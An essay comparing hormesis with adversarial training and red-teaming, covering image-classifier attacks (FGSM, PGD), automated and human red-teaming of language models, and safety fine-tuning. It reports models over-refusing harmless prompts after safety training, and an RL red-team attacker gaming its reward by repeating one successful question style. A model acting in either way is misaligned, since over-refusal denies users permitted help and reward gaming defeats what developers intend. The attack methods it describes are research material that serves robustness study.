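# Adversarial training and red-teaming compared with hormesis

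## Hormesis and the comparison with training on attacks

Hormesis is a response in which a low dose of a stressor benefits an organism and a high dose harms it. The stressor may be a poison, heat, a shortage of oxygen or physical exertion. In 1888, the German pharmacologist Hugo Schulz described small amounts of poison speeding up the growth of yeast. The word dates from a 1943 paper in the journal *Phytopathology*.

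AI developers do something that looks similar when they attack their own models under controlled conditions and train the models on those attacks, hoping to make them more resistant to attacks from outsiders. Few technical papers make the comparison explicitly, and judging it requires a fairly exact understanding of the biology.

### The dose-response curve

Glyphosate, the world's most common herbicide, provides a well-documented example of hormesis. Mollaee, Matloob and colleagues (2020), in *Response of glyphosate-resistant and susceptible biotypes of Echinochloa colona to low doses*, grew a grass weed in pots and sprayed the young plants with different doses, using ten plants for each dose. Unsprayed plants produced 33.4 grams of growth above ground. Plants sprayed with 5 grams of glyphosate per hectare produced 44.9 grams, 34% more, and set 78% more seed. The weight gain was smaller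 at 10, 20 and 40 grams per hectare. At 80 grams per hectare, plants produced 30.4 grams, slightly less than the unsprayed ones, and at 800 grams per hectare none survived.

When the team repeated the trial, the same 5-gram dose raised biomass by 118%, from 10.0 grams to 21.8, in a batch whose unsprayed plants had grown much less than those in the first trial. The response had the same shape in both trials but differed in size. In the first trial, the dip at 80 grams was too small to meet the team's own threshold for a significant difference, so that trial firmly establishes only a benefit at 5 grams and death at 800.

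A gain of 34% is typical of hormesis. In *How does hormesis impact biology, toxicology, and medicine?*, Calabrese and Mattson (2017) put the usual benefit at 30 to 60% above untreated controls, across plants, microbes and animals. They advocate the concept, and they interpret this ceiling as the limit of what an organism can do with its resources. An effect of that size is easy to miss because detecting it takes many closely spaced low doses, and most toxicity studies use few.

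Plant scientists often describe such data with a formula that Brain and Cousens devised:

y = c + (d − c + fx) / (1 + (x/e)^b)

Here x is the dose and y the response. Abbaraju, Robinson and Weiser (2023) explain the other parameters in *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships*. The response without any dose is d, and c is the level to which the response falls at very high doses. The steepness of the fall depends on b. The parameter e helps determine the dose at which the fall occurs, though it has no simple biological meaning. Hormesis is represented by f, and when f is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary S-shaped curve of a poison. Invented values (c = 0, d = 100, e = 10, b = 3) illustrate the difference.

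| Dose x | Response with hormesis (f = 10) | Response without it (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 133 | 89 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 33 | 11 |

At a dose of 5, the term fx has raised the top of the fraction from 100 to 150, while the bottom has grown only from 1 to 1.125. At a dose of 20, the top is 300, but the bottom is 9. This curve peaks at a dose of exactly 5, and the benefit is gone by 10.

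The formula describes a shape but does not explain its cause, and it does not always describe the shape well. Belz and Piepho (2012), in *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies*, fitted it and its main alternative to 23 sets of hormetic data. In 14 of them, one formula fitted clearly better than the other, and in one set neither fitted adequately.

### Why a little damage might help

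Hormesis is usually explained as overcompensation, in which mild damage switches on repair and defense systems that respond more strongly than necessary. Biologists have worked this out in most detail for heat in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. Heat damages proteins, and the worm's cells respond by making heat-shock proteins, which help to repair the damage. *Longevity and stress in Caenorhabditis elegans* describes one model in which damage rises in proportion to the stress but the output of heat-shock proteins does not. At some doses, the worm therefore makes more of these proteins than it needs for the repair, and the surplus continues to protect it.

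The range of beneficial doses is narrow. *Molecular insights into diverse heat hormesis regimens in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Chang, Heinke and Lee, 2026) reviews experiments in which one or two hours at 35 °C lengthened the worms' lives, three hours made no difference and four hours did harm.

Leftover protective proteins probably explain only part of the protection that mild stress gives. Chang, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptomic and chromatin accessibility profiling unveils new regulators of heat hormesis*, kept young adult worms at 30 °C for six hours and tracked their gene activity. About 2,800 genes changed their activity, and nearly all had returned to normal after twelve hours back at 20 °C. Yet the genes of the pre-warmed worms responded differently to a later severe heat shock than those of other worms, and more of the pre-warmed worms could still move afterwards.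 The protection was still present after 48 hours of recovery but had weakened by 96 hours.

### What is in dispute

The evidence is good for mild heat in worms. *Meta-analytic evidence for the anti-aging effect of hormesis on Caenorhabditis elegans* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pooled 26 papers on various mild stressors and found that hormesis lengthened average lifespan by 16.7%. It included only papers with a "hormesis group", so the figure estimates the size of the benefit where experimenters looked for it, not how common the benefit is. The paper also reports the opposite view, that mild stress leaves damage that builds up and speeds aging.

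The disagreement is sharpest over low-dose radiation. Calabrese and Mattson point to experiments in which a small dose of ionizing radiation reduced the mutations caused by a larger, later dose. But *Multiple Stressors in Caenorhabditis elegans Induce Stress Hormesis and Extended Longevity* (Cypser and Johnson, 2002) reports that neither ionizing radiation nor ultraviolet light made worms more resistant or longer-lived, although heat and high-pressure oxygen did both. Regulators mostly assume that cancer risk rises in a straight line from zero dose, so that no dose is safe. In 2001 the US National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements found too little evidence to abandon that assumption, while a 2005 report for the French National Academy found enough to reconsider it. Hormesis from one stressor doesn't imply hormesis from another, and this presumably applies to AI models too.

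### Hormesis and vaccination

Vaccination, the more familiar example of building protection through exposure, produces a specific defense. A vaccine presents the immune system with a harmless version or fragment of a pathogen, and the body builds antibodies and memory cells that recognize that pathogen and may also recognize close relatives. Hormesis, by contrast, activates general repair and maintenance, so exposure to one stressor may also protect against a different one, which is called cross-protection.

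In their review, Chang and colleagues call cross-protection a key feature of hormesis. In one experiment they describe, worms kept at a mild 25 °C for eighteen hours became better able to withstand severe heat, lack of oxygen and the toxic metal cadmium. Other cases are less impressive, such as Cypser and Johnson's finding that worms gained cross-tolerance between high-pressure oxygen and juglone. Juglone generates reactive oxygen, so the two stressors are similar.

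### Attacks on AI models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper on machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars, gives the standard definition, in which the attacker looks for the smallest change r to an input x that makes the model give x + r a chosen wrong label. In a well-known demonstration, noise too faint for a person to see made an image classifier label a picture as an ostrich. Researchers usually cap the change at a perturbation budget, ε, such as the most an attacker may alter each pixel.

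Adversarial training means training a model on attacks against it, each paired with the correct response. For an image classifier, the engineer computes altered images that fool the current model, labels them correctly, trains the model on them, and repeats. *Holistic Deep Learning* (2021) lists this among the most popular ways of making neural networks robust.

Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a system fail, so that developers can fix the failures. With a language model, the testers (people or other models) might look for prompts that draw out dangerous instructions or private data. The search itself doesn't change the model, so any strengthening comes later, when developers train the model on what the testers found.

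In this comparison, the dose is how much the model is attacked during training, measured by the size of the permitted changes, the strength of the attacks, or the proportion of training examples that are attacks. The adaptation is the change in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights stay the same until someone trains the model again, whereas a worm's protection fades within days.

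The response is harder to compare because biologists use "hormesis" for two kinds of measurement. The glyphosate trial measured how well plants grew with no further poison. That corresponds to clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Many of the worm experiments measured how well the animals withstood a second, harsher shock, which corresponds to robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under a stated attack.

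### Antifragility

Hormesis has mostly been linked to AI robustness through the idea of antifragility. The writer Nassim Taleb coined "antifragile" for things that gain from disorder, as opposed to robust things, which endure it, and resilient things, which recover from it. Delseny and colleagues explicitly compare antifragility to hormesis, giving the example of cells that do better after a small dose of poison, but say they are "not aware of any current AI models that can be considered antifragile".

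That was in 2021. Jin and Lee (2025), who argue for antifragile AI safety in *Position*, can list more candidates, such as industry red-teaming and rounds of training on adversarial data that people collect. They consider these partial, since patching weaknesses one at a time falls short of a system that widens the range of conditions it can handle. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses hormesis to set limits on how often an AI system should repeat a behavior.

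A system can benefit from a small stress without benefiting from disorder, so evidence of hormesis is not automatically evidence of antifragility. Taleb's definition of antifragility requires a convex response over some range, which means that varying doses do more good on average than a steady dose of the same mean size. The invented curve above is concave at low doses. A steady dose of 5 gives 133, while doses that alternate between 0 and 10 give 100 each time (if one dose does not affect the next). Some hormetic curves rise more slowly at first and would be convex there.

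The comparison matters to Jin and Lee's argument that AI systems can avert rare, catastrophic failures by learning from small, manageable ones. Their argument holds only if this learning also protects against failures the systems have not yet seen. Hormesis sometimes gives this broader protection, but vaccination mostly does not.

### Three claims to test

Taken literally, the comparison commits its supporters to three claims about AI models.

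1. *A low dose of attacks helps and a high dose harms, measured on the same outcome.* Suppose that stronger attacks in training raise a classifier's robust accuracy and lower its clean accuracy. One outcome has then improved at the expense of another, which is a trade-off. Hormesis would need a single outcome that first rises above the level of the untreated model and then falls below it.

2. *Exposure to one attack protects against others.* A model that withstands only the kind of attack it trained on looks vaccinated. How different the other attacks are matters a good deal here, for the same reason that tolerance between oxygen and juglone is weaker evidence than tolerance between heat and cadmium.

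3. *The exposed system produces the adaptation itself.* The worm does. When Chang and colleagues silenced certain of its genes, mild heat no longer conferred its protection, so the machinery that turns stress into resistance belongs to the animal. In ordinary adversarial training an engineer picks the attack, supplies the right answer and runs the algorithm that changes the weights. It is less obvious what would count as a model doing this for itself. One candidate is a model that trains against an attacker which keeps learning, although even there engineers set up the contest and decide who has won.

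## Image classifiers trained on their own adversarial examples

Image classifiers offer the longest record for testing the three claims, because researchers have trained them on adversarial examples since about 2014. Most experiments use one of three sets of labeled images. MNIST holds small gray images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 holds small color photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet holds larger photographs in a thousand classes. The main experiments date from 2014 to 2020, but the best CIFAR-10 classifiers on record in 2026 still lose some accuracy on unaltered images in exchange for their robustness.

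### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative one. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, this raises the score by εmn.

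An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.1 and ε is 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the attacker can move the score by 0.025 with each pixel and by 19.6 with all of them pushing in the same direction. If the attacker tosses a coin to add or subtract 0.25 at each pixel, most of the changes cancel out. The average shift is then 0, with a standard deviation of 0.025 × √784, or 0.7. The directed attack moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random one, even though both change every pixel by the same amount.

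For a neural network, the attacker needs a substitute for the weights. The fast gradient sign method uses this formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the cost, which measures how badly a network with weights θ classifies image x when the correct label is y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives how fast the cost would rise as each pixel brightened, and the sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. The attack takes one gradient calculation. At ε = 0.25, it made an otherwise accurate MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the test images.

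Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked images:

J̃ = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x′, y)

They set α to 0.5, which gives the two kinds of image equal weight, and kept recomputing the attacks against the current network. Error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test images. In a larger network it fell further, from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five training runs. So a dose of attacks improved performance on ordinary images, which is the kind of benefit that the glyphosate trial measured in unstressed growth. But the improvement comes from a single value of ε, so it can't show how the effect changes with dose.

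As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on images with random noise. For one network, they moved every pixel up or down by ε at random, and for the other, they changed each pixel by a random amount up to ε. The networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, so unspecific stress gave almost no protection. This counts against a close match with hormesis, in which a general stress such as mild heat switches on general defenses. A supporter of the comparison could reply that the noise was too low a dose, because in the linear example it moves the score by about 0.7, while the attack moves it by 19.6. The experiment doesn't settle this, because Goodfellow and colleagues report no result for stronger noise.

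### Training against the worst case

Networks can learn to resist one-step attacks without becoming robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that when ε was large, networks trained on the fast gradient sign method overfitted to its narrow set of examples and had no resistance to stronger attacks. They proposed training against the worst change an attacker could make:

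min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, here every change of at most ε per pixel. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximizes the loss L. In the outer part, the engineer looks for the weights θ that minimize the average, E, of these worst losses.

No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

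1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train the network on the result, using the original image's label.

For CIFAR-10, they allowed pixel changes of up to 8 on the usual 0–255 scale and took seven steps of size 2. The method could get stuck on a weak attack, so they restarted it 100,000 times on individual images. The attacks it reached were all about equally damaging. This is good evidence that no much stronger attack of the same general kind exists, but it is not evidence against stronger attacks that work differently. The engineer's program supplies both the attack and the right answer throughout, so this work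 doesn't support the third claim, that the exposed system produces its own adaptation.

A wide network's clean accuracy was 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with this method. When trained with this method, its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% against the twenty-step attack. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack is specified.

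Mądry and colleagues also found that small networks trained on strong attacks ended up giving every image the same label, although normal training could have made them accurate. In the comparison with hormesis, the harmful dose depends on the network's capacity, much as a poison's effect depends on the animal.

In the other result, an MNIST network trained at ε = 0.3 withstood attacks up to that size, with 89.3% accuracy under the strongest one tried at 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above it. Some drop is unavoidable, because an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn any image uniformly gray. Still, the network's protection ended close to the dose it had trained on, whereas mild heat helped the worms survive severe heat.

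### Accuracy at different doses

The first claim holds only if a single outcome rises and then falls as the training dose increases. The best data come from *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), in which Salman, Ilyas and colleagues trained four types of network on ImageNet at ε = 0 and at nine values from 0.01 to 5. Here ε limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change to an image, so these values are not comparable with the per-pixel limits above.

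They measured each network's clean accuracy on ImageNet and how well it transferred to other tasks. For the simpler kind of transfer, they froze the network, replaced its last layer and trained only that layer on new pictures. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for one network type, ResNet-50. Caltech-101 is a set of photographs of objects, and the task in the Cars set is to identify a car's model.

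| ε in training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-101 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 89.0 | 44.5 |
| 0.05 | 75.6 | 83.8 | 90.3 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 91.1 | 91.0 | 47.3 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 45.6 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 94.8 | 87.4 | 40.3 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 94.2 | 84.4 | 36.3 |

On ImageNet itself, training on attacks did not help this network. The other three types gained 0.1 to 0.3 points at the lowest doses, which is too small a gain to be treated as real without repeated runs.

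As the dose increases, transfer accuracy on Caltech-101 and Cars rises above the untreated level and then falls below it, as the first claim requires. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rises much more and is still well above the untreated level at the highest dose, so the harmful half of the curve is missing.

The individual curves are bumpy. For the widest network, accuracy on Cars is 38.8% at one dose but about 49% at the doses on either side. The overall rise is more reliable, because Salman and colleagues chose the best dose with one set of random seeds and measured its effect with another. Averaged over ten runs, the best attacked network scored 51.4% on Cars, compared with 44.5% for the best normal one.

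This is the closest thing to a hormetic curve in the work on image classifiers. Salman and colleagues suggest that training at a given ε teaches a network to ignore details smaller than ε, which helps when the new classes differ in coarse ways and hurts when they differ in fine ones, as car models do. The curve therefore probably doesn't come from a repair response that overshoots.

They tested the idea by shrinking all the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging them again, which removes the fine detail. Training at ε = 3 lowered accuracy on Cars from 44.5% to 40.3% with the original pictures but raised it from 13.2% to 24.2% with the blurred ones. They call their explanation a hypothesis, but it accounts for both the rise and the fall without assuming overcompensation.

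The benefit also shrinks when training on the new task updates the whole network instead of just its last layer. On the Cars dataset it disappears, and the best adversarially trained network and the best normally trained one both score 91.4%.

### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

The first claim fails for clean accuracy if attacks in training always lower it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST. With the full datasets it lowered clean accuracy, and stronger attacks lowered it further.

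The decline that Tsipras and colleagues saw seems to conflict with the improvement on full MNIST that Goodfellow and colleagues had reported. Goodfellow's weaker, one-step attacks may explain the difference. Mixing in clean images can't explain it, because Tsipras and colleagues saw the decline with mixed training too.

Tsipras and colleagues also argued that the loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, and constructed an artificial task to prove it. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but leans slightly toward the correct class.

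Suppose there are 900 weak features, each averaging 0.1 in the direction of the correct label. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that relies on it is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can move that mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

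In this task, high clean accuracy limits robust accuracy. A classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ, so clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. An attacked example, with its strong feature intact and its weak ones reversed, looks just like a rare natural example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. To be very accurate on clean data, a classifier must rely on the weak features in those rare cases. It then misclassifies the attacked examples, which are 19 times as common (95% against 5%).

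One objection is that some of these attacks change the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) considers a simplified version of the task in which the strong feature already points to the wrong class and the attacker changes the remaining features to match. Every feature then points to that other class, and the paper does not count such an input as a proper adversarial example.

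Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether classes of real pictures overlap as they do in the artificial task. They measured the distance between each training image and the nearest one from a different class, defined as the largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a typical attack changes pixels by 0.031. MNIST had a similar margin. So did a street-number dataset and a subset of ImageNet, after the team removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

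They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can move an image by less than r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class.

The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every possible image in each class, and it doesn't show how to train one. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy, partly because robust networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap and improved both clean and robust accuracy for some methods.

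Their account fits the benchmark pictures better than the artificial task does. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Tsipras and colleagues had accepted that a perfect classifier might exist for a given benchmark. They still expected robust training to reduce accuracy, since it stops networks from using the fragile features that normally help them.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on clean images, but by less than it used to. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with normally trained ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model, from 2024, has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best normally trained model. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks, with the same limit of 8 per pixel that Mądry and colleagues used.

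Comparing models of the same design gives a fairer estimate of how much accuracy is lost. The CIFAR-10 models trained against per-pixel attacks were on average 7.9 points less accurate than their normally trained counterparts, where Bunzel could find a published score for exactly the same design. Across the leaderboard's four categories, only two models beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points. Differences that small are probably not meaningful, because the baselines come from papers with varying training recipes. Adversarial training at the doses in common use very rarely improves accuracy on clean images.

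### Protection against other kinds of attack

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested whether training on one type of attack protects against others. They used three types of attack on CIFAR-10 images. A "spread" attack makes a small change to any or all of the pixels. A "concentrated" attack has a limit on the sum of its changes, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. A "rotation" attack turns the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to 3 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

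| Training | Clean | Spread | Concentrated | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |
| Spread attacks | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 8.9 |
| Concentrated attacks | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | – |
| Rotation attacks | 94.9 | 0.0 | – | 82.5 |

Training on concentrated attacks raised accuracy under spread attacks from zero to 53.4%. Training on spread attacks protected much less against concentrated ones, and training on either spread or rotation attacks gave almost no protection against the other. Spread and concentrated attacks both add noise to pixels, so the one clear case of cross-protection is between similar stressors, like the worms' cross-tolerance between oxygen and juglone. For attacks as different as noise and rotation, the classifiers' protection looks specific to the attack used in training, as with vaccination, rather than hormetic.

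Tramèr and Boneh used the artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues to show why protection against one attack might not carry over to another. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists small changes to every feature, but an attacker allowed a total change of 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to +1. A classifier that relies on the 900 weak features resists that attack, because a total change of 2 barely moves their average, but small changes to all of them can fool it. They proved that no classifier for this task can average better than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

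An earlier sign of cross-protection was misleading. Mądry and colleagues had reported that their MNIST network, trained on attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, also resisted attacks with a limit on the change's overall Euclidean size. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network of the same design and found that its first layer filtered out pixel values below a threshold. Gradient-based attacks therefore had no gradient to follow and failed even when a damaging change existed. When Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that need no gradients, accuracy fell to 11.3%, only slightly above the 8.5% of a normally trained network.

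Training on several attacks at once helps, but the network is less accurate against each attack than one trained on that attack alone. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on whichever of the spread and concentrated attacks was worse for each image, and it scored 65.7% and 62.5% against them, respectively. Networks trained on only one of the attacks scored 71.0% and 66.2%.

A network trained on several attacks can still misclassify images that combine them. One network trained on both spread and rotation attacks had 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either one for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend a weaker version of each. More recent classifiers also have uneven protection. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several ways of limiting the size of a change, and reported an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points.

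## Red-teaming language models and training on what it finds

A single program can attack an image classifier and retrain it, but with language models, red-teamers usually carry out the attacks and developers decide later what to do about the results. Two early studies from 2022 show how little red-teaming alone changes a model, although the chatbots they tested were much weaker than those of 2026.

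### Using one model to attack another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the search for harmful answers. One language model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier flags the harmful ones. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller version of it flagged offensive replies.

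They compared four ways of generating questions. In zero-shot generation, the attacker simply continues a list of questions to ask someone. In few-shot generation, it first sees five earlier questions, mostly ones that drew offensive replies. In supervised learning, engineers fine-tune the attacker on the zero-shot questions that worked. In reinforcement learning, they start from that fine-tuned attacker and reward it according to how likely the classifier thinks it is that the reply was offensive. They also penalize the attacker for drifting from its original wording:

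loss = α × (drift penalty) + (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss)

A lower α lets the attacker optimize the reward more freely. The table shows how often each method succeeded and how varied its questions were, with questions written by paid human attackers for comparison.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies (%) | Unique three-word phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 70.5 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 66.8 |
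| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Human attackers | 11.7 | 69.1 |

Half a million zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies from the chatbot. The most successful attacker's questions drew offensive replies more than ten times as often, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It repeatedly generated questions about what the chatbot would do if no one could see it, because these often drew offensive replies.

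### Why narrow attacks cover few failures

The attacker repeats itself because its reward depends only on the chatbot's reply. The five-hundredth question about invisibility gets as much reward as the first, but a developer learns almost nothing new from it. Training the chatbot to handle invisibility would stop most of this attacker's questions from working, but would leave other failures in place, such as the insults and offensive jokes that the zero-shot questions also found.

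The classifier also limits coverage, since one that detects hate speech will not flag misinformation. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, warn that an attacker may end up drawing out only profanity even when its classifier can detect other harms. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that attackers trained by reinforcement learning became less varied as they became more successful.

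In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) took 1,024 prompts from each of several automated attackers, fine-tuned four small language models to refuse them, and tested the models against a range of attackers. Without this training, the models blocked 39.6% of attacks on average. Training on prompts from a plain reinforcement learning attacker raised that to 81.5%, and training on the most varied prompts raised it to 99.7%.

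So even narrow exposure gave a good deal of protection, but it left gaps. Models trained on the runner-up's prompts still failed against 31% of the most varied attacker's attacks, while models trained on the most varied attacker's prompts failed against 0.07% of the runner-up's. Variety may not explain the whole difference, because the varied prompts were also more effective attacks.

### Finding a failure and repairing it

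The third claim requires the exposed system to adapt on its own. The Gopher chatbot did not change in response to half a million hostile questions. Only the attacking model learned from the chatbot's failures, and any repair was left to the chatbot's developers.

Perez and colleagues suggested several repairs, which act on different parts of the system:

- Developers can edit the chatbot's prompt, for example by adding a conversation in which a speaker rejects an offensive premise. This changes its behavior but not its weights.
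- They can filter the training data. One offensive joke that the chatbot told appeared 546 times in its training text, and deleting it would help only future versions.
- They can block particular phrases in the output, which needs no retraining.
- They can train the model on its failures, for instance by lowering the probability of the original bad reply.

Perez and colleagues call this kind of advance repair "blue teaming" and consider it perhaps the most important advantage that developers have over outside attackers. Developers can also query the model without limit, inspect its weights and search its training data. But an outsider needs only one successful attack and may look for a harm that the developers had not considered. Perez and colleagues propose training the attacker and target together to repeatedly find and fix failures, but they leave the learning methods to future work.

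The third claim becomes too easy to satisfy if a supporter of the comparison defends it by counting the whole company as the organism, with its developers as the repair machinery. A bridge with a maintenance crew would then also count as producing its own adaptation, and we would learn nothing about AI models from the claim.

### Does training on red-team data make models harder to attack?

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, went a step further and used the attacks to build defenses. They had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Choices made while attacking the largest prompted model then trained a preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness. (It also learned from separate data on helpfulness.)

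There were four types of target at each size:

- a plain language model;
- a model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a system using rejection sampling, in which the prompted model writes 16 replies and the preference model selects the two least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights so that replies score well with the preference model.

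The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by harmlessness score, and the other types showed no such trend. The experiment can't establish that larger models gain more from exposure to attacks, because it included no RLHF model trained without the red-team data. The data alone can't explain the trend, because rejection sampling used the same preference model, and therefore the same attacks, but did not improve with size.

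The measurement is also partly circular, since RLHF trains a model to raise the same score that was used to measure the improvement. Attackers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with model size, but these ratings may have been too noisy to reveal one. Raters who judged a sample of the same conversations agreed poorly, with a score of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

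Rejection sampling offers better evidence that the preference model helped, because the same prompted model was easier to attack without the preference model, by both the scores and the attackers' ratings. However, Ganguli and colleagues thought that the system was often harmless because it was evasive. This result fits poorly with the comparison to hormesis, because the attack data made the system safer without any adaptation in the model writing the replies.

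Human attackers also left gaps. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by filling in templates. Anthropic's own staff found a successful type of attack that the dataset didn't contain.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides a before-and-after test of cross-protection, the second claim. The researchers trained Meta's Llama-3-8B to refuse plainly worded harmful requests while keeping its behavior in ordinary conversations close to the original. They then tried five kinds of more elaborate attack that this training had not included. Success rates fell for four of them, in one case from 48.8% to 13.5%, but rose for the fifth from 8.9% to 14.3%.

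This protection carried over more broadly than it did between noise and rotation in image classifiers. But all five attacks were attempts to get a harmful answer to a harmful request, so they may be more like the training examples than they appear.

### Over-refusal

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. This over-refusal is analogous to the drop in image classifiers' accuracy on clean images after adversarial training.

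In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 answers from Llama-3-8B to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts. Three classifiers voted on which answers were harmful, and the researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that drew both harmful and safe answers. They then trained the model on half of these prompts, each paired with a safe answer the model had given to it. The table gives the results in percent. "Look-alikes" are harmless prompts written in the style of an attack.

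| Training prompts | Successful attacks | Look-alikes refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 |
| Hardest half of attacks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| Random half of attacks | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| Hardest half plus look-alikes | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| Random half plus look-alikes | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |

Training on the hardest attacks cut successful attacks by four-fifths, but the model then refused a third of ordinary prompts and most look-alikes, which are harmless prompts that resemble attacks. This training raised refusals of look-alikes by 61 points, while fine-tuning on harmless prompts raised them by only 10, so most of the increase came from the attacks. Adding look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data reversed some of the unnecessary refusals but let a few more attacks succeed.

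This experiment also comes closer than most to the third claim, because the model generated the correct answers itself. But the engineers chose the prompts and used classifiers to identify safe answers, and the weights changed only when the engineers trained the model.

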